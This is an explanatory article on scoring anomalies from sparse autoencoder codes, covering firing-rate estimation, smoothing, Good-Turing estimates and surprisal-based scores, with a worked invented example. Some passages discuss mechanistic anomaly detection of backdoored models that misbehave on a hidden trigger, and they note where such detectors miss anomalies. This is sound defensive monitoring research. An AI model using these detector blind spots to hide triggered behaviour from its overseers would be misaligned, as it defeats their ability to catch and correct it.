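# Anomaly scores from rare latents, rare co-activations and the density of sparse autoencoder codes

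## Sparse codes, clean reference data and anomaly scores

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers attach to a larger one to break the larger network's internal state into parts. It rewrites the vector that the larger network computes at some layer as a short list of active units, drawn from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers mostly use these lists to interpret language models and image classifiers, but they can also use them to detect anomalies. To do this, they collect lists from inputs known to be normal, fit a statistical model to them, and score each new input by how improbable its list is under the model. Some methods look for single units that rarely fire, some look for pairs that rarely fire together, and others model the whole set of active units or measure how far a new list is from those already collected.

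### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one activation vector per token at each layer. In the Qwen language models covered by *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of ready-made SAEs, this vector has between 2,048 and 5,120 entries. An SAE applies two steps to such a vector x, which McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write as follows:

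f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The first line is the encoder. The matrix W_enc has one row for each hidden unit, and there are many more hidden units than entries in x. Multiplying by W_enc and adding the offset b_enc gives every hidden unit a raw value, and the activation function σ then sets most of these values to zero. The second line is the decoder. Each hidden unit has one column of W_dec, which is a direction in the model's activation space, and the decoder adds up the columns of the active units, each weighted by its unit's activation. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets so that the result x̂ is close to x while few units are active.

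These hidden units are called latents. McDougall and colleagues prefer the word to "features" because it distinguishes the directions an SAE has learned from the concepts the language model supposedly represents, which need not match. Some latents correspond to a recognisable subject, but Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found some that track how far a token is from the start of its sentence and others that promote words beginning with a particular letter.

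The choice of σ affects anomaly scores. Early SAEs for language models used the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and a training penalty on the sum of the activations. The penalty keeps the number of active latents small, but it also pulls every positive activation toward zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues avoided this in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) by using the TopK function, which keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. The designer chooses k directly, so training needs no penalty. The main alternative, JumpReLU, gives each latent its own learned threshold, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. The number of active latents therefore varies from token to token, and the training penalty only steers it toward a target.

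TopK keeps k latents active for every token, so the number of active latents carries no information. A latent that would otherwise fire can drop out because others are stronger, and an unusual latent can become active only by displacing a familiar one. JumpReLU applies a separate threshold to each latent, regardless of the others, so the number of active latents can vary, and an unusually high or low count may itself be a sign of an anomaly.

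The full vector f(x) is the code of a token, though an image classifier may have one code per image. The latents with non-zero values form the active set, which records which latents fire but not how strongly. Codes are very sparse. The SAEs that McDougall and colleagues trained for Google's Gemma 3 models have from about 16,000 to about a million latents, with targets of 10 to 150 active at a time. Fifty active latents are 0.3% of the dictionary in the narrowest SAE and 0.005% in the widest. *Qwen-Scope* covers widths from roughly 32,000 to 131,000, with k set to 50 or 100. Gao and colleagues trained a much larger SAE, with 16 million latents, on OpenAI's GPT-4. About 7% of those latents were dead, meaning they had not fired once in 10 million tokens, and without countermeasures the share of dead latents in their experiments reached 90%. An SAE's nominal width can therefore overstate how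 many latents are in use.

### Dictionary data and clean data

A detector of this kind uses two datasets, which often differ in practice. The dictionary data are the inputs used to train the SAE, and they determine which directions it learns. The clean data are reference inputs that the user trusts to contain no anomalies, and they determine what counts as normal.

Most people who work with language models download an SAE instead of training one. McDougall and colleagues trained their SAEs on text from the same distribution as Gemma 3's training text, then adapted copies for the chat models using conversations in which Gemma wrote the replies. Anyone monitoring a model in a particular job would still have to gather clean data from that job. Sometimes an SAE's training data can't be reused at all. According to *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026),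 the Qwen-Scope SAEs depend on proprietary training data, whereas its own SAEs for Qwen models use FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of web text.

Published statistics on how often each latent fires may come from yet another source. Sun and colleagues trained some of their SAEs on a billion tokens of one web corpus, OpenWebText, and measured firing on 100 million tokens of another, C4. The interpretability site Neuronpedia lists the Pile, a text collection, as the data set for *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, its page on one SAE for Gemma 2. Anyone who uses that page's figures to describe normal traffic is assuming that the traffic resembles the Pile.

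The gap can extend to the network itself. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) applied SAEs trained on their original models to versions they had since fine-tuned to misbehave on cue. At the other extreme, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on an image classifier's activations for the standard ImageNet-1K photographs, then averaged the codes of the same photographs to get a normal profile for each class.

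If the dictionary is trained on the same data that serves as the clean reference, nearly every latent that isn't dead will have fired somewhere in that data, so a test input is unlikely to activate one that hasn't. If the dictionary is trained on data from the whole web and the clean data comes from one narrow task, many latents never fire on the clean data. Some of these will fire as soon as the subject changes, even if nothing is wrong.

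### Where the idea came from

The wider project is called mechanistic anomaly detection. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit research group, described it in November 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of finding out what a model knows when its outputs do not reveal it.) Christiano's example is a model that predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. In a trusted set of cases, a diamond appears on camera because it is really in the vault. In a new case, the model again predicts a picture of the diamond, but a robber has swapped in a fake or tampered with the cameras. The predicted pictures may be the same, but the model arrived at them differently, so the detector should test whether the normal reason for the prediction still applies.

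Christiano distinguished this from ordinary anomaly detection, which looks for inputs that are odd in themselves. The target here is an input that the model handles in an odd way, whether or not the input itself looks odd. Christiano suggested backdoors as a first test. The experimenter trains a model to behave differently when a hidden trigger is present, gives the defender only clean data, and sees whether the defender can recognise the inputs that carry the trigger. Because the model is known to use two distinct mechanisms, it is easy to check whether a method tells them apart.

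ARC hoped to formalise "reasons" as a kind of heuristic argument about a model's weights. A statistical model of SAE codes takes far less computation but is much cruder. A code lists which internal directions are active, so it is closer to the model's processing than the raw text is, but it doesn't show why they are active. Using codes to detect anomalies therefore relies on the hypothesis, stated by Johnston and colleagues, that anomalous behaviour produces internal activity that is a statistical outlier relative to normal activity. Even if that is true, harmless inputs on unfamiliar subjects also produce outlying codes, and a score computed from the code alone cannot distinguish these from codes produced by a new mechanism.

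In an exchange on a web forum for alignment research, one participant objected that dictionary learning is a poor basis for anomaly detection because the dictionary is learned from a data set, and it would have a latent for the anomaly only if that data already contained the anomaly. One response was that an SAE without such a latent should reconstruct the activation unusually badly, so the size of the error could reveal the anomaly. This prompted the question of why the autoencoder would need to be sparse, since this test doesn't use the code.

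A longer reply offered two ways around the objection, though its writer claimed only that they were plausible. One could train the SAE on all available data, including untrusted data that may contain unlabelled anomalies, and use the trusted data only to establish which latents are normal. Alternatively, the correlations between known latents might change on anomalous inputs even if the SAE was trained only on normal data, and these correlations might be more informative than those between raw activations.

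The objection seems strongest for narrow dictionaries and for networks that have changed since the SAE was trained. A behaviour added by later fine-tuning may have no latent, however broad the original text was. The objection is weaker when the SAE was trained on general web text and the anomaly consists of ordinary content in the wrong place. The reply about correlations also has some support in the way SAEs work. A TopK SAE returns k latents for any vector. When the dictionary lacks a direction, part of that direction goes into the reconstruction error x − x̂, which a score on the code does not measure, and part may activate known latents that point in a similar direction. Those latents may then activate in combinations that never occurred on clean data. Only experiments can settle how often this happens and whether it is visible above the normal variation in codes.

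### Scores, thresholds and how to compare them

Every method in this family fits a model to the codes of the clean data, uses the model to turn the code of a new input into a single number, and raises an alarm when the number crosses a threshold. A higher number usually means a more unusual input, but Karmacharya and colleagues score similarity to normal codes, so their method raises an alarm when the score is too low.

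Johnston and colleagues call this the online setting. The detector learns only from trusted data and must catch an anomaly the first time it occurs. In their offline setting, the detector may also use the unlabelled test inputs, which makes the task easier because a cluster of similar anomalies can show up as a pattern in the test data. Fitting doesn't require labelled anomalies in either setting, but researchers use labels afterwards to evaluate how well a score works.

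They mostly report two measures for that. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input. Suppose three anomalies score 9, 6 and 2, and four normal inputs score 1, 3, 4 and 5. The anomaly scores higher in nine of the twelve possible pairs of an anomaly and a normal input, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it doesn't require choosing a threshold, but it doesn't show how a detector would perform at any particular threshold.

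FPR95 is the share of anomalies that a detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. If 60 out of 200 anomalies fall on the normal side of that threshold, FPR95 is 30%. Lower values are better. FPR stands for false positive rate, where "normal" counts as the positive verdict, so a false positive is a missed anomaly.

AUROC and FPR95 can disagree. The older methods that Karmacharya and colleagues ran on the image classifier ResNet-50 include one that uses the distance to the nearest training examples and another that uses the classifier's largest raw output. Averaged over test sets of unfamiliar kinds of image, both have an AUROC of 0.872, but FPR95 is 34.1% for the nearest-neighbour method and 40.3% for the largest-output method. The nearest-neighbour method therefore misses noticeably fewer anomalies when both accept 95% of normal inputs. That setting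 may not be workable, because it raises a false alarm on the other 5%, which is 50,000 alarms per million normal tokens.

### An invented example

To see how the scores differ, suppose an SAE has 16,384 latents, with exactly 50 active on every token, and the clean data contains 1,000,000 tokens. These sizes are realistic. The SAE on the Neuronpedia page has 16,384 latents, and McDougall and colleagues used 50 active latents as one of their targets for SAEs of about that width.

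The firing rate of latent j, written p_j, is the share of clean tokens on which it is active. With 50 active latents per token, the rates of all 16,384 latents add up to 50, so the average rate is about 0.003, though individual rates vary widely.

The ordinary token has 50 active latents, each with an activation of 1 and a firing rate of 0.02, so each was active on 20,000 clean tokens. All 1,225 pairs of these latents are common in the clean data. Four test tokens each differ from the ordinary token in one way.

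| Token | Change from the ordinary token | Record in the clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | Every latent fired on 20,000 tokens; every pair is common |
| A | One latent gives way to another | The new latent never fired |
| B | One latent gives way to another with rate 0.02 | The new latent is as common as the rest, but it never fired together with one of the 49 that remain |
| C | Same active set, but one latent fires at 5 instead of 1 | Every latent and every pair is common |
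| D | Five latents give way to five others with rate 0.0001 | Each of the five new latents fired on 100 tokens |

All activations are 1 except the one in token C. In token A, the new latent had never fired before, so its pairs with the other 49 latents are also new. In token B, only one pair is new, and one of the latents in that pair also forms 48 common pairs.

Token A might come from a trigger phrase or from a language missing from the clean data. Token B might come from text that combines familiar subjects in an unfamiliar way, such as a chemical procedure in a bedtime story. Token C has familiar content at an unusual intensity. Token D could come from a passage on a specialist topic that the clean data occasionally cover, and it may well be harmless.

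## How often latents fire, and estimating it from finite clean data

In the invented example, every firing rate is known. In practice, we have to estimate each rate by counting firings, and most latents fire so rarely that the count is small or zero. How much this matters depends on how widely the true rates vary.

### The spread of firing rates

In 2024 Gao and colleagues measured how often each latent in their TopK SAEs fired over 15 million tokens and found that the logarithm of the firing rate was roughly Gaussian. Most latents therefore fire at close to a typical rate, and about equal numbers fire ten times more often and ten times less often. The lower end of the distribution partly reflects their training procedure, which includes steps to revive dead latents.

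Later work on search engines found a different shape. *Latent Terms* (Clavié, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on dense retrievers, which turn text into vectors so that a search engine can match queries to documents. Over MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, the latents' frequencies were approximately Zipfian, like those of words, where the r-th most common word appears about 1/r times as often as the most common one. The fit is loose because a group of latents is extremely common and the frequencies below that group fall less steeply than those of words. For SAEs on image models, the fall is steeper. *Visual Words Meet BM25* (Han, Park and Seo, 2026) fitted power laws with exponents from 1.20 to 2.32, compared with about 1 for words. However, it kept only the 16 strongest latents per image, so a latent that fired weakly counted as silent.

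The two shapes imply different numbers of very rare latents. Under Zipf's law, the number of latents grows about tenfold with each tenfold drop in rate, until the dictionary has none left. Under a log-Gaussian spread, the number of latents peaks at the typical rate and falls at lower rates. It isn't clear which is the better default. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests SAEs on artificial data, uses Zipfian rates, but this is an assumption borrowed from the statistics of natural data.

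Some of the disagreement may arise because Gao and colleagues counted tokens, while Han and colleagues counted whole images. If tokens were independent, a latent that fires on 2% of them would appear in 87% of 100-token passages. Counting by passage or image therefore bunches the frequencies of common latents near 100%.

### Dense latents and ultra-rare clusters

Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. Gao and colleagues examined the densest latents in several SAEs for GPT-2 small and repeatedly found the same ones. One fires more and more towards the end of the context (on about 40% of tokens), another fires more towards the beginning (35%), a third marks the first token (30%), and a fourth responds to repetitive text (20%).

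For some time it was unclear whether dense latents were an artifact of SAE training. Sun and colleagues tested this by removing the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the model's activations, then training a new SAE on what was left. Almost no dense latents appeared. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents appeared again. This is good evidence that dense latents reflect something in the model itself.

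Dense latents are a small share of the dictionary but take up a noticeable part of each code. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues found 21 dense latents that promote or suppress words with a particular first letter, and these made up a fifth of the layer's dense latents. The layer therefore has about a hundred dense latents, which must fill more than ten places in the average active set. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, found across hundreds of SAEs that the ten most frequently firing latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and over 30% in some SAEs.

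The firing rates of latents that fire often are easy to estimate because the counts are huge, but the estimates may not carry over to new inputs. For example, the rate of a latent that tracks position depends on document length. Gao and colleagues used contexts of 64 tokens, so their figures would be a poor guide to firing rates in a long conversation.

Some SAEs have a separate cluster of ultra-rare latents. *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* describes an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on a one-layer language model, in which about 60% of latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Their encoder directions were nearly identical, and on one input 95% of them (about 9,300) fired. A reader of the post suggested that these latents were on their way to dying. Training pushes a useless latent to fire as rarely as possible, and if one direction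 minimizes firing best, all the useless latents will converge on it. A second SAE trained with a different random seed had the same direction, so it seems to depend on the model and not just on chance in training.

Not all SAEs have such clusters. The same author found few ultra-rare latents in SAEs for a two-layer model, and Gao and colleagues saw no separate low-rate group in theirs. It helps to plot the rates before scoring rarity, because a score that sums the latents' surprisals would count a single event in a cluster thousands of times.

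### How width, sparsity and seed change the rates

With 50 latents active, widening the dictionary from 16,384 to 131,072 latents cuts the average firing rate from about 0.3% to 0.04%. An SAE eight times as wide needs eight times as much clean data to give the average latent the same number of firings. Gao and colleagues and *Llama Scope* (2024), a collection of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B, report that the typical latent also fires less often in wider SAEs when k stays fixed.

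Allowing more active latents raises the average firing rate and can also change the shape of the distribution. In *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced JumpReLU SAEs, the share of latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens stayed below 0.06% even in the SAEs with the most active latents per token, and fell close to zero in the sparsest ones. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs for GPT-2 small began to use many dense latents at around k = 256, and did so strongly at k = 512. Han and colleagues tested an image search method that gives more weight to rare latents. It ranked a correct match first for 50.8% of bird photographs at k = 16 but only 3.8% at k = 128. They explain that with so many latents active on every patch of an image, most latents appear in nearly every image, so none is informative. An anomaly score based on rarity would presumably fail for the same reason.

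The training objective also affects how often latents fire. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) compares three kinds of SAE with 32 active latents each. The median latent fired on 0.43% of tokens in a TopK SAE, 0.24% in a variant that uses gradients to account for a latent's effect on the model's output, and 1.10% in SAEs trained end to end to preserve the model's output.

Two SAEs with identical settings can learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 latents that differed only in their random seed, and found that just 30% of the latents were shared. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than ReLU SAEs did. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, linked how consistently a latent reappears across seeds to how often it fires. They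 trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations and checked, for each latent in one SAE, how many of the others contained a latent with a similar direction. Latents that reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for those that reappeared in at most 5%.

A score that emphasises rare latents therefore tends to favour those that another training run might not produce. These unstable latents also tend to respond to surface details such as fragments of words, capitals and punctuation, and removing them barely affected the model's predictions. Still, the average firing rates of stable and unstable latents differ only by a factor of 2.4, so many rare latents are presumably stable. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents of different SAEs span much the same region of activation space, so a second SAE may respond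 to the same inputs through different latents. Firing rates measured for one SAE can't be reused for another.

### A latent that never fired

In token A of the invented example, one latent had not fired on any of the 1,000,000 clean tokens, but its true rate may still be above zero. If the true rate is p and tokens are independent, the chance of no firings on N tokens is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/N, known as the rule of three. Here, the latent may be dead, or it may fire as often as three times per million tokens of normal text.

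A raw estimate of zero also breaks any score that uses logarithms, because the surprisal of an event with probability zero is infinite. The usual remedy is additive smoothing, which pretends that each latent was active on α extra tokens and silent on α more:

p̂_j = (c_j + α) / (N + 2α)

Here c_j is the number of clean tokens on which latent j fired. Common choices for α are 1 and 0.5. For N = 1,000,000, the estimates per million tokens are:

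| Clean firings | 95% range for the true rate | Estimate with α = 0.5 | Estimate with α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 100 | 81 to 122 | 100.5 | 101 |
| 20,000 | about 19,700 to 20,300 | 20,000 | 20,001 |

The choice of α has no practical effect on the estimate for a latent with 100 firings. For a latent with none, raising α from 0.5 to 1 doubles the estimate but lowers the surprisal only from 14.5 to 13.8 (in natural logarithms). Search methods use both values when they weight rare latents. *Decoding Dense Embeddings* (Park, Kim and Ko, 2025) adds 1 to the number of passages in which a latent fires. Han and colleagues weight a latent that fires on n of N images by ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), which simplifies to the surprisal with α = 0.5.

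### How many new latents to expect

Smoothing deals with one latent at a time, but a detector that looks for never-seen latents also needs to know how often normal text will activate one. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (Ayed, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem for any data in which each observation is a set of features. It extends Good's 1953 method for estimating the chance that the next animal caught belongs to a new species.

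Latent j will be new on the next token if it was silent on all N clean tokens and then fires. Adding up these probabilities gives the expected number of new latents:

M = Σ p_j (1 − p_j)^N

The expected number of latents that fire exactly once on the clean data, K₁, has a similar form:

E[K₁] = Σ N p_j (1 − p_j)^(N−1)

Dividing the second sum by N gives the first, except for one factor of (1 − p_j) in each term, which is nearly 1 for any latent rare enough to contribute much to either sum. So M is approximately K₁/N.

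The intuition comes from leaving out each clean token in turn and counting how many of its latents fire on none of the others. These are the latents that fire once in the whole set, so the total over all N tokens is K₁ and the average is K₁/N.

Suppose that in the invented SAE 4,000 latents never fired on the clean data and 400 fired exactly once. The expected number of new latents on the next normal token is 400/1,000,000 = 0.0004, or one every 2,500 tokens. This estimate doesn't depend on the number of silent latents, which is useful because many of them may be dead. Giving each silent latent the α = 1 estimate of one per million adds up to 0.004 new latents per token, ten times too many. Dividing 0.0004 among the 4,000 silent latents gives an average rate of one in 10 million, which is a better estimate for a silent latent if nothing else is known about it.

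Token A contains a single new latent, so any threshold on the novelty count that catches it must also flag every normal token with a new latent. If each of those normal tokens has only one new latent, that is 400 false alarms per million tokens. The rate stays the same however long the detector runs, unless someone adds more clean data and refits it. Requiring two new latents would lower the rate but would miss token A.

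The formula for M requires tokens to be independent, but not latents, because expected values add up even when latents are dependent. The confidence interval that Ayed and colleagues derive does require independent latents. With 12,384 latents seen and 400 seen once, its upper end is about 0.0011, nearly three times the estimate, and latents that fire together make the true uncertainty larger. A single clean token that set off an ultra-rare cluster could raise K₁ by thousands. A safer figure for false alarms is the share of clean tokens that contain at least one latent seen nowhere else, since it counts such a token only once.

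### Counting documents instead of tokens

But tokens are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share a subject, a language and a style, and the model carries information forward from one to the next. Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied stay on for long runs of consecutive tokens. A latent for a specialist topic may fire 100 times in one article and never again, so its count overstates the evidence for its firing rate.

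This affects token D, whose five unusual latents each fired on 100 clean tokens. If those firings came from 100 documents, the estimated rate of 0.0001 is fairly reliable. If they came from one document, the rate on future text could easily be ten times higher or lower.

Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size, N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of tokens per document and ρ is the correlation between firings in the same document. With 2,000 documents of 500 tokens and ρ = 0.1, a million tokens carry about as much information as 20,000 independent ones. But ρ differs between latents and is hard to estimate for rare ones.

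A simpler approach is to count documents, replacing c_j with the number of documents in which the latent fires and N with the total number of documents. If a latent never fires in 2,000 clean documents, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/2,000, so the latent could still fire in up to 0.15% of normal documents.

The Good-Turing estimate also changes, because it now uses the latents that fired in exactly one document, however many times they fired there. If there are 1,500 of these, the next normal document should contain 1,500/2,000 = 0.75 new latents on average, compared with 500 × 0.0004 = 0.2 from the token count. If new latents appear independently, 53% of normal documents contain at least one, compared with 18% under the token-based estimate. The token-based estimate is too low because it leaves out every latent that fired several times in its only document. If many documents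 come from the same user, website or template, it is better to count users, sites or templates instead.

### Small and narrow clean data

K₁/N is large when the clean set is small, so a large value is a warning that more data is needed. Collecting more data lowers it, but only slowly when the rates are heavy-tailed. Ayed and colleagues simulated 100,000 features whose rates follow Zipf's law, with about 12 features present in each observation. The next observation contained 7.0 new features on average after 50 observations, and still contained 4.0 after 1,000. *Llama Scope* treats about 10% of latents silent over 100,000 tokens as satisfactory for a trained SAE, and notes that these include both ultra-rare latents and failures of training. The two can't be distinguished with a sample of that size, because by the rule of three each silent latent could still fire up to 30 times per million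 tokens.

A narrow clean set is more dangerous because K₁/N can be reassuringly low, yet the estimate applies only to new inputs of the same kind. For example, a million tokens of customer-service chat may contain few latents that fired once. This correctly implies that few new latents will fire in further customer-service chat, but it doesn't predict how many will fire when a customer pastes in a legal contract.

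A narrow set of images can leave most of an SAE's latents unused. The image SAE of Han and colleagues has 18,432 latents, 16 of which fire on each image. Their formula, which assumes that each image draws its 16 at random from the whole dictionary, predicts that the 5,994 training photographs in their bird collection would use about 18,300 latents. None of their seven collections, which include birds, cars, aircraft and food, used more than 3,240, and one used only 527. Unequal firing rates explain part of the gap, and narrow subject matter probably explains much of the rest. If someone used the bird photographs as clean data, at least 15,000 latents would never fire. Smoothing would give them all the same tiny rate, although some may fire often on photographs of cars.

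It partly helps to compare each count with the latent's firing rate on broad text or images. If a latent fires on 0.1% of web-text tokens, it should have fired about 1,000 times in a million clean tokens. A count of zero shows that the clean data lack whatever the latent responds to, so a firing on a new input may only mean that the subject has changed. If the latent almost never fires on broad text either, a firing is harder to explain by a change of subject alone.

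## Scoring the rarity of single latents

The simplest anomaly scores give each active latent a rarity value based only on its own count in the clean data, then combine these values into one number. Fitting such a score requires only one count per latent, so it takes little compute even for a dictionary of a million latents. The scores differ in how steeply the value rises as latents get rarer, and in whether they add the values, average them or keep only the largest.

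### The novelty count

Johnston and colleagues used the novelty count, which they call "L0 distance". If S is the active set of the new input and c_j is again latent j's count in the clean data, then:

novelty(S) = number of latents j in S with c_j = 0

The novelty count needs no probabilities or smoothing. It also works for TopK SAEs, which Johnston and colleagues used, because the number of never-seen latents can vary even though the total number of active latents is fixed. However, a latent that fired once in a million clean tokens adds nothing to the count, just like one that fired on half of them. In the invented example, token A has a novelty count of 1 and all the others have 0, including token D, whose five unusual latents each fired on 100 clean tokens.

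Raising the cut-off to count every latent with c_j ≤ 100 would catch token D, which would score 5 while token A would score 1, but it would also cause more false alarms. If 1,000 latents each have a firing rate of about 0.0001, an average of 0.1 of them fire on each normal token, so at least one fires on up to a tenth of normal tokens.

### Summed surprisal

Summed surprisal needs no cut-off, because the weight of each active latent rises gradually with its rarity:

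surprisal(S) = Σ −ln p̂_j, summed over the latents j in S

The score is in nats because it uses natural logarithms. A latent with a firing rate of 0.02 adds 3.9 nats, and one with a rate of 0.0001 adds 9.2. The never-seen latent in token A, with a smoothed rate of 0.5 per million, adds 14.5.

Search engines have long used the same weight, called inverse document frequency (idf). If a word occurs in n of N documents, its idf is ln(N/n), which is the surprisal of finding it in a random document. If we treat latents as words and clean tokens as documents, summed surprisal is the total idf of the active latents. A search engine adds up the weights of only the words that a query and a document share, whereas the anomaly score adds up the weights of all the active latents in one code. *SCADE* (2024) uses idf to score anomalies in command lines, so that words found in few other commands raise the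 score.

Two variants use the same terms. Mean surprisal divides the sum by the number of active latents, and maximum surprisal keeps only the largest term. The example tokens score as follows:

| Token | Novelty count | Summed surprisal | Mean surprisal | Maximum surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 195.6 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| A (one never-seen latent) | 1 | 206.2 | 4.12 | 14.51 |
| B (one new pair) | 0 | 195.6 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
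| C (one strong activation) | 0 | 195.6 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| D (five rare latents) | 0 | 222.1 | 4.44 | 9.21 |

The sum is 10.6 nats higher for A than for the ordinary token, and 26.5 nats higher for D. B and C score no higher than the ordinary token on any of these measures, and more clean data wouldn't help, because every latent in them is common.

### One very rare latent or several fairly rare ones

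Swapping an ordinary latent for one with a rate of 0.0001 adds 5.3 nats, half as much as swapping in the never-seen latent, so three such swaps add more than one never-seen latent does. The choice of smoothing can't reverse the order of A and D, because the never-seen latent would need an estimated rate of about 6 in 100 trillion just to bring A level with D, and no realistic amount of clean data could justify that rate.

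D may not deserve the higher score, because adding surprisals treats the five rare latents as independent evidence. Seeing them together is very surprising if they fired on different clean tokens. But if they all fired on the same 100 tokens, perhaps from one specialist article, they reflect a single unusual event, which the sum counts five times. The count for each latent is the same in both cases.

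The sum can also hide token A. In real codes the active latents have a wide range of firing rates, so the sum varies from one normal token to the next. If the surprisals of active latents have a standard deviation of 2 nats and vary independently, the sum over 50 latents has a standard deviation of 14. Token A's extra 10.6 nats would then be well within normal variation. Maximum surprisal would reveal token A, provided that normal tokens seldom contain a latent that rare. But the maximum uses only one of token D's five unusual latents, and its 9.2 nats may be a common maximum among normal tokens. Using both scores may help, but each would produce false alarms.

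A steeper weight makes a sum behave more like a maximum. *Rethinking Representativeness and Diversity in Dynamic Data Selection* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2026) uses an SAE to choose training examples for a classifier. It defines a latent's rarity as 1/c_j and sums this over the active set. A latent that fired once gets a weight of 1, and one that fired 100 times gets 0.01, so it takes 100 of the second kind to match one of the first. With surprisal, it takes fewer than two. If we count the never-seen latent as half a firing, token A scores about 2.0 on this measure and token D about 0.05, which reverses their order.

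Zhou and colleagues look for rare latents because examples that contain them cover material that would otherwise be rare in the classifier's training data. They therefore treat high-scoring examples as useful for training.

### Silent latents and the Bernoulli likelihood

The scores so far ignore latents that stay silent. The independent-Bernoulli model includes them by treating each latent as a separate biased coin that comes up active with probability p_j. The negative logarithm of the probability of an active set S is then:

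−ln P(S) = Σ −ln p_j (over latents in S) + Σ −ln(1 − p_j) (over latents not in S)

In the invented example, the second sum has 16,334 terms. There is no need to compute them for every token, because the formula can be rearranged:

−ln P(S) = B + Σ ln((1 − p_j)/p_j) (over latents in S)

Here B is the sum of −ln(1 − p_j) over the whole dictionary, which is the same for every input and so doesn't affect how inputs rank. Including the silent latents therefore only changes the weight of each active latent from its surprisal to its log odds of being silent.

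The change is negligible for rare latents. At a rate of 0.02, the weight falls from 3.91 to 3.89. Token A still gains 10.6 nats, token D gains 26.6 instead of 26.5, and B and C still gain nothing.

Using the full Bernoulli likelihood instead of summed surprisal matters for dense latents. A latent that fires on half of all tokens has a weight of zero in the Bernoulli score, and one that fires more often has a negative weight, so its firing makes an input look more normal. The Bernoulli score can also detect when a usual latent is missing. If a latent fires on 99% of clean tokens, it adds 4.6 nats to the Bernoulli score when it doesn't fire, but nothing to summed surprisal. Few latents are dense enough for this to matter, since one that fires on 2% of tokens adds only 0.02 nats when it doesn't fire.

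Both weights appear in text search. The classic idf in the BM25 ranking formula is ln((N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5)), which is the Bernoulli weight with α = 0.5. Han and colleagues used a version that adds 1 inside the logarithm. This version equals surprisal and can't go negative for latents found in more than half of the images.

Under the Bernoulli model, if no latent fires more than half the time, the most probable single code is the empty one, even when normal tokens have 50 active latents. Any particular set of 50 is less probable than the empty set, but there are so many sets of about 50 that together they account for nearly all the probability. A token with only five active latents, each with a rate of 0.02, would therefore score as more normal than a typical token, even though its low count is unusual.

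*Bayesian Autoencoders* (2021) reports a related failure in image models that apply a Bernoulli likelihood to pixel values. The likelihood can be higher for images with many zero pixels, such as handwritten digits on a black background, than for images of clothing, which have fewer. As a result, it separated normal from unfamiliar images with AUROCs below 0.5, worse than chance, while a Gaussian likelihood scored above 0.9. For SAE codes, it would help to flag unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones.

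### Fixed and varying numbers of active latents

With TopK, the number of active latents is fixed at k, so no code is empty. The sum and the mean also rank inputs identically, because the mean is the sum divided by k.

The SAE activates exactly 50 latents on every token, so the latents can't be independent. Independent latents whose rates add up to 50 would produce exactly 50 active latents on only about 6% of tokens, so the Bernoulli model gives about 94% of its probability to codes that the SAE can't produce. This does little harm to the ranking, because restricting the model to codes with 50 active latents, while keeping the same weights, shifts every score by the same constant. The fixed count also creates only a tiny average correlation across the 134 million pairs of latents. Latents that respond to the same subject depend on each other much more strongly in any kind of SAE.

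With ReLU or JumpReLU, the number of active latents varies, and this variation can affect the sum more than rare latents do. Each extra latent with a firing rate of 0.02 adds 3.9 nats, so three extra common latents outweigh the never-seen latent in token A, and seven outweigh all five rare latents in token D. If 2,500 latents each fire independently on 2% of tokens, the number active averages 50 with a standard deviation of 7, which alone gives the sum a standard deviation of 27 nats.

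You can't always tell from an SAE's name which case applies. Park and colleagues used BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number of active latents across a batch of training inputs. When the SAE is in use, it applies a fixed threshold instead, so the number of active latents varies between inputs.

Averaging surprisal over the active latents removes the direct effect of their number, but it also reduces the effect of a single rare latent. Replacing one latent with a never-seen one raises the mean by about 1.1 nats in a code with 10 active latents and by 0.07 in one with 150. Another option is to compare each token's summed surprisal only with the sums of clean tokens that have a similar number of active latents. This keeps the number of active latents from affecting the score without shrinking a rare latent's contribution.

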